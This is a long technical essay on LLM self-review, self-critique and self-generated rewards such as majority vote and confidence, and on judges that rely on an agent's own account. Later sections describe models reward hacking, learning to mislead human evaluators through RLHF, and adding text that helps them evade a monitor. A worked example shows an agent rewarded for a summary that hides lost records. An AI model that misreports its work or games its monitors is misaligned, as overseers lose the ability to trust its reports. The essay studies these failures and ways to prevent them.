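Developers often test a reviewer on stored examples because they can reuse them and already know which are bad. To test self-review, they insert a stored patch into the conversation as though the model had written it, then ask the model to rate it. The last two rows of the table show what such a test would find. Claude Sonnet 4 separated GPT-5's working patches from its failing ones almost perfectly, even though the conversation presented them as Claude's own.

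Suppose failing patches get at most 4 in a test like this, and working ones at least 7. The developer sets the system to approve anything rated 6 or above. In use, the model rates patches it really has just written, and it gives some of the failing ones a 7. The system approves them, which the developer could not have predicted from the test.

The table alone doesn't prove that authorship causes the difference, because the rows with lower scores also have a different reviewer. Khullar and colleagues got better evidence by having each model rate every model's patches. The inflated ratings were concentrated where a model rated its own, which they take as a sign that models in some way recognise their own answers. However, the bias can still appear with fixed examples. In tests of everyday computer use, models also gave lower risk ratings to stored actions that they hadn't taken.

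The obvious remedy is to copy the work into a fresh context and present it in the user's message. This takes more compute, because the model must process the text again instead of reusing earlier computations. A fresh context also leaves the model's preferences and gaps in knowledge unchanged, so it can remove self-attribution bias without removing self-preference. The same format problem could affect confessions, in which a model reports on its own conduct. Khullar and colleagues didn't test long, multi-step conversations, where the bias could be larger or smaller.

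### Critique, revise, repeat

So far the model has only given a rating. In self-critique it also uses its assessment to change the work:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. A prompt asks the same model to criticise the draft, usually against written criteria.
3. The model rewrites the draft in response to the criticism.
4. The new draft goes back to step 2.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, credits a 2023 method called Self-Refine with formalising this loop, and traces the idea to Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. Constitutional AI uses the loop to make training data. People write a list of principles, such as avoiding harmful advice. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against one of the principles and revises it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the revised answers. In a second stage, a model chooses the answer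 in each pair that better follows the principles. These choices are used to train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

The principles come from people, but a model decides whether an answer satisfies them. If its critique misses a flaw, the flaw stays in the revised answer, and the trained model learns to imitate it.

### Scores that rise while the essays don't improve

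Self-critique can mislead even without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays. One copy of the model acted as author and another as judge, with different instructions but the same scoring guide. The judge gave written feedback and scores out of 10, the author revised the essay, and the cycle ran five times.

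The team then hired 23 people with backgrounds in the humanities. Three of them scored each version using the same guide, without seeing the earlier versions. Another copy of the model scored each version on its own.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop scored the revised essays much higher than people did, and the human scores fell in the final round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The copy that was given each essay on its own scored them close to the human scores. The model could therefore grade these essays about as well as people, but not when it was also given the revision history.

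Pan and colleagues varied how much of that history each role saw. When author and judge both saw one earlier round, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones, and they diverged more when both saw three. When one saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant. The length of the history can't explain this, since the mismatched pairs saw more text in total than the pairs that saw one round each. The team hypothesizes that two copies of a model reading the same history misinterpret the scoring guide in the same way, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly considers improvements.

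GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and its human scores were rising by the end. Both models are now old, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment suggests an easy precaution: have a copy of the model score each draft without the history. In the experiment, that copy's scores didn't guide the revisions. If they had, the essays might have come to suit the copy too, as answers came to suit the judge in Zhou's self-play experiment.

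### Bad drafts and blind spots

A poor draft can also make the next attempt worse. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models difficult problems, either alone or with one or two failed solutions, and told them to verify each solution before writing their own. The failed solutions typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. On an arithmetic puzzle in which four numbers must make 24, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, dropped from 78% to 42% when shown one failed attempt. GPT-5 was much more robust. With one failed attempt, it lost at most about 6 points on any of four sets of competition problems and did slightly better on one.

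The new answers to the puzzle resembled the failed ones in structure as well as wording. Telling the models that the earlier attempt was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B got worse with each round of revising its own answers, but taking the most common answer from several independent attempts improved its results. Removing or rewriting the failed attempts helped, as did training models to start over, but neither fully solved the problem.

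These failed attempts came from a shared pool, and GPT-5 never saw its own, so the harm doesn't depend on a model having written the attempts itself. Commit-first judging addresses a similar problem, where seeing an answer influences a solution that is supposed to be independent.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found that models also recover from an error less often when it is in their own reply than when it is in the user's message. The study placed the same error in either position and let the model continue. The "blind spot" is the proportional drop in the model's recovery rate when the error is in its own reply. For example, if a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is in the user's message, but in only 28 when it is in the model's own reply, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average across 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%.

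Tsui traces the gap to training data. In the usual collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no word that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while data written by reasoning models contains many. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced it by 76%. The models were therefore able to fix these errors but weren't doing so. However, every problem in the main tests contained an error, so these figures don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

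Tests with planted errors also probably overstate how well the remedy works in practice. Tsui separately collected errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected. When these were shown in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to recognise the rest, wherever they appeared in the conversation.

### Does a fresh context find more errors?

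*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh-context review by having Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, technical documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its complaints that pointed to a planted error.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | F1 |
|---|---|---|
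| Fresh session | The work only | 28.6% |
| One review in the same session | The full history | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the original request | The request and the work | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The full history and the first review | 21.7% |

The fresh-session review clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its small lead over a single review in the same session could easily be chance. An earlier version of the paper had reported a significant advantage over the single review too, but Song withdrew that claim after finding that one set of results couldn't be verified and that the advantage came from a single run. The fresh sessions also reviewed in English and the others in Korean, which weakens the comparison.

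This is much weaker support for fresh contexts than Khullar and colleagues found, but the two experiments measured different things. Song's reviewers had to find errors, while Khullar and colleagues' models only rated the work. Song also planted all the errors in this comparison after the model had finished, so the reviewer was not judging its own mistakes. That is close to a test on fixed examples, where self-attribution bias is often weak. A preliminary case study in the supplement to Song's paper looked at natural errors.

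### Loops without new information

If repeated review in one context adds little, a model that keeps revising its own answer should eventually stop making progress. DeVilling's LessWrong post *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding* describes an experiment in which three small models were repeatedly told to review and improve their previous answer. Over ten rounds, the amount of text that changed between versions fell by about 55%. On tasks with a known answer, the revisions often made wrong answers tidier without correcting them.

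A model should leave a finished answer alone, so less change isn't necessarily a fault. The more important finding is that wrong answers persisted. In other runs, DeVilling supplied the result of one calculation, factual lookup or program after the loop had started, and the amount of change rose by 28%. But any new text would prompt some rewriting, and DeVilling doesn't report in the post how many more answers became correct.

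A model that reviews its own work without outside information can detect only some of its errors. Rereading can reveal a contradiction between two paragraphs or a sum that doesn't add up. But if the model has the wrong date for a treaty and uses it consistently, another round of review won't reveal the mistake. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* makes the same distinction, stating that internal feedback can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

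### Where self-critique works

Self-critique is most likely to work when checking is easier than producing and the evidence is in the work itself. A model may overlook a required section while drafting a long report, but it needs only the instructions and the report to notice the omission. Other examples are the grammar in Pan and colleagues' essays and the number puzzles and integrals that Simonds and colleagues used.

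In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) compared the two situations using one judge. In an open-ended task, an agent repeatedly revised its work to get better results from simulated users it couldn't observe. It described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the results stayed the same or got worse. A strong judge that read the work, the latest change and its own earlier verdicts did little better. Of the changes it accepted, 44% had made the results worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

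When a second task let the judge check success from the work itself, its false acceptances fell to zero. The open-ended task had required measurements from outside the conversation, which the judge could not get by reading more carefully. This was a small pilot study with one agent, but it separates the judge's ability from the evidence available to it.

The judges in Pombal and colleagues' study sometimes wrongly passed their own outputs, even on requirements as simple as avoiding commas. When a program can perform the check, it is safer to run the program and give the model the result. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) describes a method called CRITIC, which bases the critique on the results of external tools. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, papers in which a model corrects itself unaided have become rare, and almost every new self-correction system in 2026 uses some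 outside signal, such as running code, searching documents or using a separate error detector.

When no program can check the work, developers can use a different reviewer. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system that trains on its own experience but has a separate frontier model diagnose its failures. The designers didn't give this job to the model they were training because they expected that model to reinforce its own errors. People handle some unclear cases and approve each new version before release. The outside reviewer can still be wrong, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest choosing one whose solutions differ from those of the model it reviews.

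## Using agreement or confidence among a model's own answers as the reward

Some training methods use no reviewer. They reward the answer a model gives most often when it answers the same question many times, or they reward the answers it is most confident in. These methods need only questions, which are much easier to collect than questions with trusted answers.

### Votes and confidence scores

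*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the voting method mentioned earlier. Its experiments used a vote among 64 answers to choose the label for each question, then updated the model with GRPO on 32 of those answers.

The team trained each model on the same benchmark questions they later used to test it, but never showed it the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly.

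Gains on this Qwen model are weak evidence that the votes carried information. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the true answers. Other model families improved little or got worse with random rewards. But Zuo and colleagues' method also raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B from 26.8% to 35.0%, so Qwen's peculiarities can't explain all of the method's gains.

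Voting requires final answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays. Confidence rewards avoid this requirement by using the probabilities the model assigns to tokens as it writes. In the table, p(v) is the probability of token v at one position in the answer, and V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary.

| Reward | How the trainer computes it |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most frequent one, otherwise 0 |
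| Self-certainty | Average over positions of −(1/V) × the sum of log(V × p(v)) over all tokens |
| Token-level entropy | Average over positions of the sum of p(v) × log p(v) over all tokens |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average over positions of log p(the token written) |
| Probability | Product over positions of p(the token written) |

With a vocabulary of two tokens, self-certainty is 0 when the model splits its probability 50–50 between them, 0.51 when the split is 90–10, and 1.61 when it is 99–1.

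None of these formulas includes the correct answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, it gets the same reward as it would if that answer were right, so the reward can't show that the answer is wrong.

### Why the favourite answer wins

Majority-vote reward makes a model more likely to give the answer it already favours. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of this effect from the usual training objective, in which the model maximises its expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from its current behaviour.

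1. The policy that does best on this objective multiplies the current probability of each output by e<sup>r/β</sup>, where r is the output's reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
2. The reward is 1 for outputs with the majority answer and 0 for all others, so the multiplier is e<sup>1/β</sup> for the majority and 1 for the rest.
3. Let p be the current probability of giving the majority answer. Before rescaling, the majority has p·e<sup>1/β</sup> and the rest have 1 − p. Dividing the majority's part by the total gives its new probability:

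p′ = p·e<sup>1/β</sup> / (p·e<sup>1/β</sup> + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts with probability 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93, whether or not it is right. If it is right, the model's accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 93%, but if it is wrong and the right answer started at 0.30, accuracy falls from 30% to about 3%.

He and colleagues call this process sharpening. They prove that the policy converges on its initial majority answer if the majority never changes and each update makes that answer more likely. A real update moves only part of the way to p′, so convergence takes longer than in the example. Their analysis extends to confidence rewards, which also increase the probability of answers the model already finds likely.

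To see sharpening on individual questions, the team trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

Collecting more votes doesn't correct a wrong majority. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a different answer. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability that a single sample is right. A vote among m samples misses the model's more likely answer with probability at most

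e<sup>−2m(ρ − ½)²</sup>

If ρ is 0.6 and m is 255, this is about 0.6%, so the label is almost certainly right. By the same calculation, the label is almost certainly wrong if ρ is 0.4. The earlier condition for trusting a majority of readings relied on a known limit, q, on how many could be wrong, and no such limit is known for a model's own samples.

### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems to compare rewards based on majority vote with rewards based on true answers. On three competition benchmarks, the model trained on majority votes at first matched and sometimes beat the one trained on true answers. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, the pattern known as collapse.

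The team then varied four training settings across five kinds of reward. Nearly every combination eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings they found for voting led to collapse after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. The form of the decline depended on the reward:

- **Majority vote and self-certainty** declined most slowly.
- **Probability** made answers too short. Multiplying probabilities penalises length: if every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer earns 0.35 and a 50-token answer earns 0.005.
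- **Both entropy rewards** led to repetition, because a model can raise its average confidence by padding an answer with text that is easy to predict.

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the self-certainty of two models kept rising while their accuracy on a set of validation problems fell to zero. The team's remedy compares answers at several levels of confidence instead of using one average, and rewards an answer only if it beats most of the others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with this method averaged 39.2% over twelve benchmarks at the end of training, compared with 34.5% for the best checkpoint trained on average self-certainty. The method makes better use of the model's confidence, but it adds no evidence about whether a confident answer is right.

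The time to collapse also depends on the model. In He and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. They propose using this time as a quick test of how much a model would gain from training on true answers. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more from that training, and the test used less than a fifth of the tokens the training did. Measuring collapse as they define it requires true answers, because the definition depends on how often the reward agrees with the true one, although they say the test needs none.

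*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) traces such differences to earlier training. Qwen models, which had been trained on a lot of mathematics, could learn from rewards based on their own outputs, while Llama models mostly couldn't. The Llama models' written reasoning often failed to support their final answers. A lack of variety wasn't the problem, since their answers were more varied than Qwen's. After further training on mathematical text and worked reasoning, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could learn from these rewards too.

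Average accuracy can hold steady or rise during training even as a model loses the ability to solve some problems. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which this happened to three models. Across the three, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. Sharpening can produce this pattern, because a model that becomes more reliable on problems it usually solves can also stop finding answers it used to reach only occasionally.

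### Why more problems can cause collapse

He and colleagues found that training on more problems made the model collapse here, although more data usually makes a model more robust. They trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems and gave every run the same 600 updates. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. In three repeated runs, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

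Training on small sets was safe even when the majority votes were wrong. The team chose 32 problems on which the model's initial majority answer was almost always mistaken. The model became more confident in those mistakes, yet its scores on other problems improved. The team suggests that a model can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour much, and found that the model changed much less overall with 32 problems than with 512. Voting is therefore a reasonable way to adapt a model to a small set of questions. For example, training on the 40 problems of one competition didn't lead to collapse.

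Sharpening alone doesn't explain why the number of problems matters. If training only moved the model toward its own most likely answer on each problem separately, adding problems should make no difference. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on the parameters that problems share.

In Ding's simplified model, each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −. The policy's preference on problem i is z<sub>i</sub>, the logarithm of the odds that it answers +. A value of zero means that it is undecided, and a large positive or negative value means that it is confident. The preference has two parts:

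z<sub>i</sub> = u<sub>i</sub> + λv

The term u<sub>i</sub> affects only problem i, while v shifts every problem in the same direction, and λ sets the strength of that shift. In a language model, v could be a tendency toward short answers or toward a particular number.

Voting pushes each preference further in the direction it already leans. If p is the probability of answering + and each vote uses three samples, the average push is

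F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is zero when the policy is evenly split between answers. It is strongest when the policy gives its most common answer about 79% of the time, and it fades as that share approaches 100%.

Suppose the model leans toward + on half the problems and toward − on the other half, so that their pushes on v cancel out. Random sampling then nudges v toward +. The model becomes more confident on the problems that lean toward +, so they push harder, and less confident on those that lean toward −, so they push back less. This difference moves v further toward +, which widens the difference. The process continues until the model's confidence on most problems passes 79%, because beyond that point greater confidence weakens the push.

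The outcome depends on whether the individual problems settle before the shared preference v grows large. Each update averages over all the problems, so each u<sub>i</sub> receives only 1/N of the training signal, and individual problems settle more slowly as N grows. v receives signal from every problem, so its growth rate depends on λ² but not on N. With enough problems, v has time to reverse the answer to every problem that leaned the other way. The policy then gives the same answer to every problem, and its votes are unanimous.

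Ding expresses the balance as λ²NG. Here G is the logarithm of the strongest possible push divided by the push at the initial confidence, a, which is the starting size of each z<sub>i</sub>. In simulations, collapse became likely when λ²NG reached about 2.6. The critical number of problems then follows in three steps:

1. Take a = 0.5, which means the policy initially gives its favourite answer 62% of the time. The push at this point is 0.058, and the strongest possible push is 0.096.
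2. G is the logarithm of 0.096/0.058, or about 0.51.
3. With λ = 0.1, N = 2.6/(0.1² × 0.51), or about 500 problems.

Ding's simulations with these values put the threshold at 536 problems. Because λ was chosen for illustration, the closeness of this figure to the 512 problems in He and colleagues' experiment does not confirm the prediction. Doubling λ to 0.2 would cut the predicted threshold to about 130. The simulated threshold also rose with initial confidence, from 189 problems at a = 0.15 to 8,740 at a = 1.1, and policies that started above the 79% point never collapsed.

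Ding also trained a small neural network to decide whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. A version built so that no parameter could push all answers the same way never collapsed. Restoring a shared push brought collapse back, and a strong enough push made it almost certain. This is good evidence that shared parameters can cause collapse.

The formula was much worse at predicting which networks would fail. Forecasts made from the initial network were on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. A bonus for balancing the two answers kept them balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on a different pattern unrelated to the task. Ding didn't test pretrained language models, so developers can't yet use the formula to choose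 a safe number of problems.

### How wrong votes can still help

Voting can work even though so many majority answers are wrong, partly because most of the rewards are still right. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in Zuo and colleagues' work, only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so most of them don't match a wrong majority and correctly receive no reward.

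Suppose a model answers a question ten times and the right answer is 42. Three of its answers are 7, one is 42, and the other six are each a different wrong number. Because 7 is the most common answer, it wins the vote and becomes the label. The three 7s wrongly earn a reward of 1, and the 42 wrongly earns 0. The other six answers correctly earn 0, so six of the ten rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

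The share of correct rewards understates the problem. In the example, every reward of 1 went to a wrong answer, and GRPO gives each of those answers an advantage of +1.53, compared with −0.65 for each of the others. The protection also weakens during training. Once sharpening has raised the share of samples with the answer 7 to 93%, at least 93% of the rewards are wrong.

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) give a more complete explanation. They argue that a wrong label for a question has little effect on the model's answer to that question because each update combines the training signals from many questions. In batches of 64 to 128, a question's own signal accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

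The team used the same set of responses to compute the update that voting would produce and the update that true answers would produce. They then measured the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. After correcting for the noise from using a limited number of questions, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for all five models. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update from voting still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

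The errors cancel because each points in its own direction. When a batch grows from 1 question to 100, the combined size of unrelated errors grows about tenfold, while a signal that all the questions share grows a hundredfold. What matters is therefore whether the errors have something in common, more than how many there are. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true rewards in two ways:

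| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True rewards, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True rewards, flipped according to answer length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True rewards, flipped according to answer length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

An estimate can be slightly above 1 because of sampling error. At the same error rate, random flips left the direction of the update unchanged, while flips that depended on length turned it away from the truth. Average self-certainty scored 0.902, probably because it favours the same kind of answer on every question.

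Training on some questions can also correct the model's majority answer to others. Of 134 hard problems that the model never trained on, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, 13 of those 66 had a correct one, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. This fits Zuo and colleagues' finding that a model can become more accurate than its own initial majority vote, which could not happen if training only sharpened its answers to each question separately.

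Training on true answers still worked better than training on votes. Training on votes raised single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from true answers. But the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 answers rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training on true answers. Training on votes had mostly taught the model to give its most common answer more consistently.

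Wilson and colleagues' runs were short, and they stopped the analysis at 20 steps. Their result is compatible with Ding's. They found wrong votes are harmless as long as the errors have no common direction, and Ding describes how a common direction can grow out of random noise. Wilson and colleagues' own measurements showed early signs of this, with errors from successive steps building up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

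### Proofs, programs and purchased labels

Outside information can prevent collapse even without true answers to every question. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first confirmed that wrong majority answers cause the collapse by leaving out every question that had one, after which training stayed stable. In practice, a developer doesn't know which questions those are, so the team looked for the ones where a true label would help most.

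The measure is the distance between the advantages computed from the true label and those computed from the vote. If four samples answer A, A, B and C, the vote picks A.

| Right answer | Advantages from the true label | Advantages from the vote | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| B | −0.58, −0.58, +1.73, −0.58 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 3.55 |
| None of these | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 2 |

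A label helps most when a minority of the samples are correct, because it both stops the model from learning the wrong answer, A, and teaches it to prefer the correct one, B. If no sample is correct, the label can only stop the model from learning a wrong answer.

The trainer can't calculate this distance before getting the label, so two small trained classifiers estimate it from the spread of answers, their lengths and the model's internal activity. Based on the classifiers' output, the trainer keeps the votes that look reliable, gets labels for the unreliable questions with the largest expected distance and discards the rest. With labels for 20% of the questions, this method consistently beat voting alone and came much closer to the performance of training with every label.

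The choice of questions mattered. In a preliminary comparison, training still collapsed when the team picked the questions at random. Rentschler and Roberts kept their self-judging model stable at 10% with randomly chosen answers, but they gave the answers to a judge, which may have applied what it learned to other questions. Voting doesn't carry over in this way, so true labels on some questions don't correct a wrong vote on another.

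A proof checker can supply the outside information automatically. *Checking the Checkers* describes JURY-RL, which chooses an answer by a vote among the model's samples and makes the reward depend on a proof of that answer in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can verify. One of three models averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks when trained this way, compared with 35.56 when trained on true answers.

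Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement matches the original question. If a model translates "at least three" as "exactly three", a valid proof could support a wrong answer. This check greatly reduces errors but doesn't remove them, since 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were correct.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight in the vote to answers that pass a check with an external tool. If three samples give a wrong answer that fails the check and two give a right answer that passes, doubling the weight of the two makes the right answer win 4–3 instead of losing 3–2. Without such a check, the popular wrong answer would earn the reward and gain votes in every round. Wrong majorities are common on hard questions. *Checking the Checkers* reports that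 the majority in this study was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems.

Only 25% to 39% of the answers the tool-based checker approved were right. Weighting votes by its verdicts still beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding every answer it rejected made results worse. This is probably because extra weight mostly changes close votes, where the label from plain voting was already doubtful, whereas discarding answers can overturn a large, correct majority when the checker is wrong.

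### What agreement can establish

Without such help, a developer can't tell from the votes which majorities are wrong. As Wang, Wang and colleagues point out, a model's most likely answer can be wrong and still win by a wide margin. Their method therefore deals only with errors from small samples, by training more cautiously on close votes. It matched or beat the best existing voting method in 24 of 30 tests.

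Agreement between repeated answers to one question is a weak form of consistency. A stricter test would look at different statements and require, for example, that a claim and its negation not both be true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, showed that this isn't enough to identify the truth either. They examined contrast-consistent search, a method that trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activity. For each yes-or-no question, the classifier gives one probability, p<sup>+</sup>, that "yes" is correct and another, p<sup>−</sup>, that "no" is correct. Training minimises

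(p<sup>+</sup> + p<sup>−</sup> − 1)² + min(p<sup>+</sup>, p<sup>−</sup>)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second requires one of them to be close to 0. A classifier that gets every answer right has a perfect score of zero. But so does one that answers "yes" whenever the question mentions a city and "no" otherwise. Its p<sup>+</sup> is 1 and its p<sup>−</sup> is 0 when the question mentions a city, and the values are reversed when it doesn't, so both terms are always zero. The same holds for any feature that divides the questions into two groups. When the team added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, the classifiers often learned to detect the word instead of the answer.

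Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had much more success with a related idea in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their algorithm searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. Fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on true labels in tests of mathematical correctness and common misconceptions. The method failed when the desired labels reflected an arbitrary preference, such as liking poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model made that pattern stand out.

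The two results are compatible. Farquhar and colleagues proved that many sets of labels can be perfectly consistent, and Wen and colleagues found that on some familiar tasks, the set that is most coherent according to a pretrained model is close to the truth. Consistency can therefore recover what a model already represents clearly, but it can't show whether that is the truth or, say, a widespread misconception. Wen and colleagues knew their method had worked because they could compare its labels with the true ones. On questions that nobody can answer independently, a coherent set of false labels would look just as good as a true set.

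## Judges that read the model's account of its work

When a model spends hours moving a database or researching a question, no two attempts end the same way, so the trainer can't score them by majority vote and needs a judge to grade each one separately. The judge rarely has time to inspect everything the model did, so it checks part of the work and relies on the model's own account for the rest. That account may be a closing summary, an argument for the answer or the reasoning the model wrote along the way.

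In an invented example, an agent must move a shop's 10,000 customer records to a new database. The judge reads the agent's summary and looks up a few records. Here are the grades for four attempts, with the advantages that GRPO would calculate from them:

| Attempt | Records moved | Agent's summary | Grade | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | All records moved | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | 10,000 | All records moved | 1 | +0.58 |
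| C | 9,000 | All records moved | 1 | +0.58 |
| D | 9,000 | 1,000 records missing | 0 | −1.73 |

Attempts C and D lost the same number of records, but the update makes C's behaviour more likely and D's much less likely. The contrast between them can only train the model to leave the loss out of the summary.

This resembles the way reference-free judges score answers by how plausible they look. Commit-first judging doesn't help here, though, because a judge that can solve a mathematics problem for itself still can't work out by reasoning whether 1,000 records went missing.

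### Persuading human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Earlier studies had prompted or trained models to mislead, whereas this one used standard rewards.

In the reading task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and had to pick one and argue for it. The team trained one version with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a reward model built from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers.

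In the programming task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote solutions to problems with an average of 34 tests each. In a pilot, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation among the human verdicts themselves.

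Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program. They could consult the passage or run the program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong answers accepted |
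|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The models' own accuracy barely improved. People who read answers from the model trained on judgments of arguments did worse than if they had guessed between the two options, which would be wrong half the time.

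The fault lay in the reward, not in careless evaluators. The readers used their full three minutes throughout, and the students spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds, up from 540). When the team rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

Before training, the reading model often invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence looked authoritative. Training also made the programs harder to follow, so the students evaluating them relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

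The models are small and old, and the evaluators had little time, so the effect sizes may not apply to current models or to careful expert review. The result matters because nobody designed the rewards to encourage deception.

### Persuading model judges

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that altering an agent's written reasoning can change a model judge's verdict even when the agent's actions stay the same.

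Training can also change the text a model writes to accompany its work. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, gave Qwen3-4B programming problems with a loophole in the grading and penalised solutions that a larger model, acting as judge, flagged as exploiting it. In most runs, Qwen3-4B learned to use the loophole anyway. The solutions that used it came with more explanatory text than those from runs without the judge, and such text made the judge somewhat more likely to miss the exploit.

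Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that had access to the ground truth but gave the wrong verdict at random. Those that were right 70% or 90% of the time matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors give the policy no pattern to exploit. As in Zhou's experiments, a judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it held up during training.

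### Grading the record instead of the claims

A judge can avoid relying on the account by grading what the model left behind. In the database example, that would mean the following:

1. The computer running the task keeps a log of every command and its output, which the agent can't edit.
2. The judge lists what the instructions require, such as that every record arrives intact.
3. The judge looks for evidence of each requirement in the log or the finished work, for instance by counting the records in both databases.
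4. The judge uses the agent's summary only to find relevant evidence. A claim without evidence earns nothing.

Attempts C and D would then both get 0, and the advantages would be +1, +1, −1 and −1. D would no longer get a lower reward than C for writing an honest summary instead of a false one, but it wouldn't get a higher reward either.

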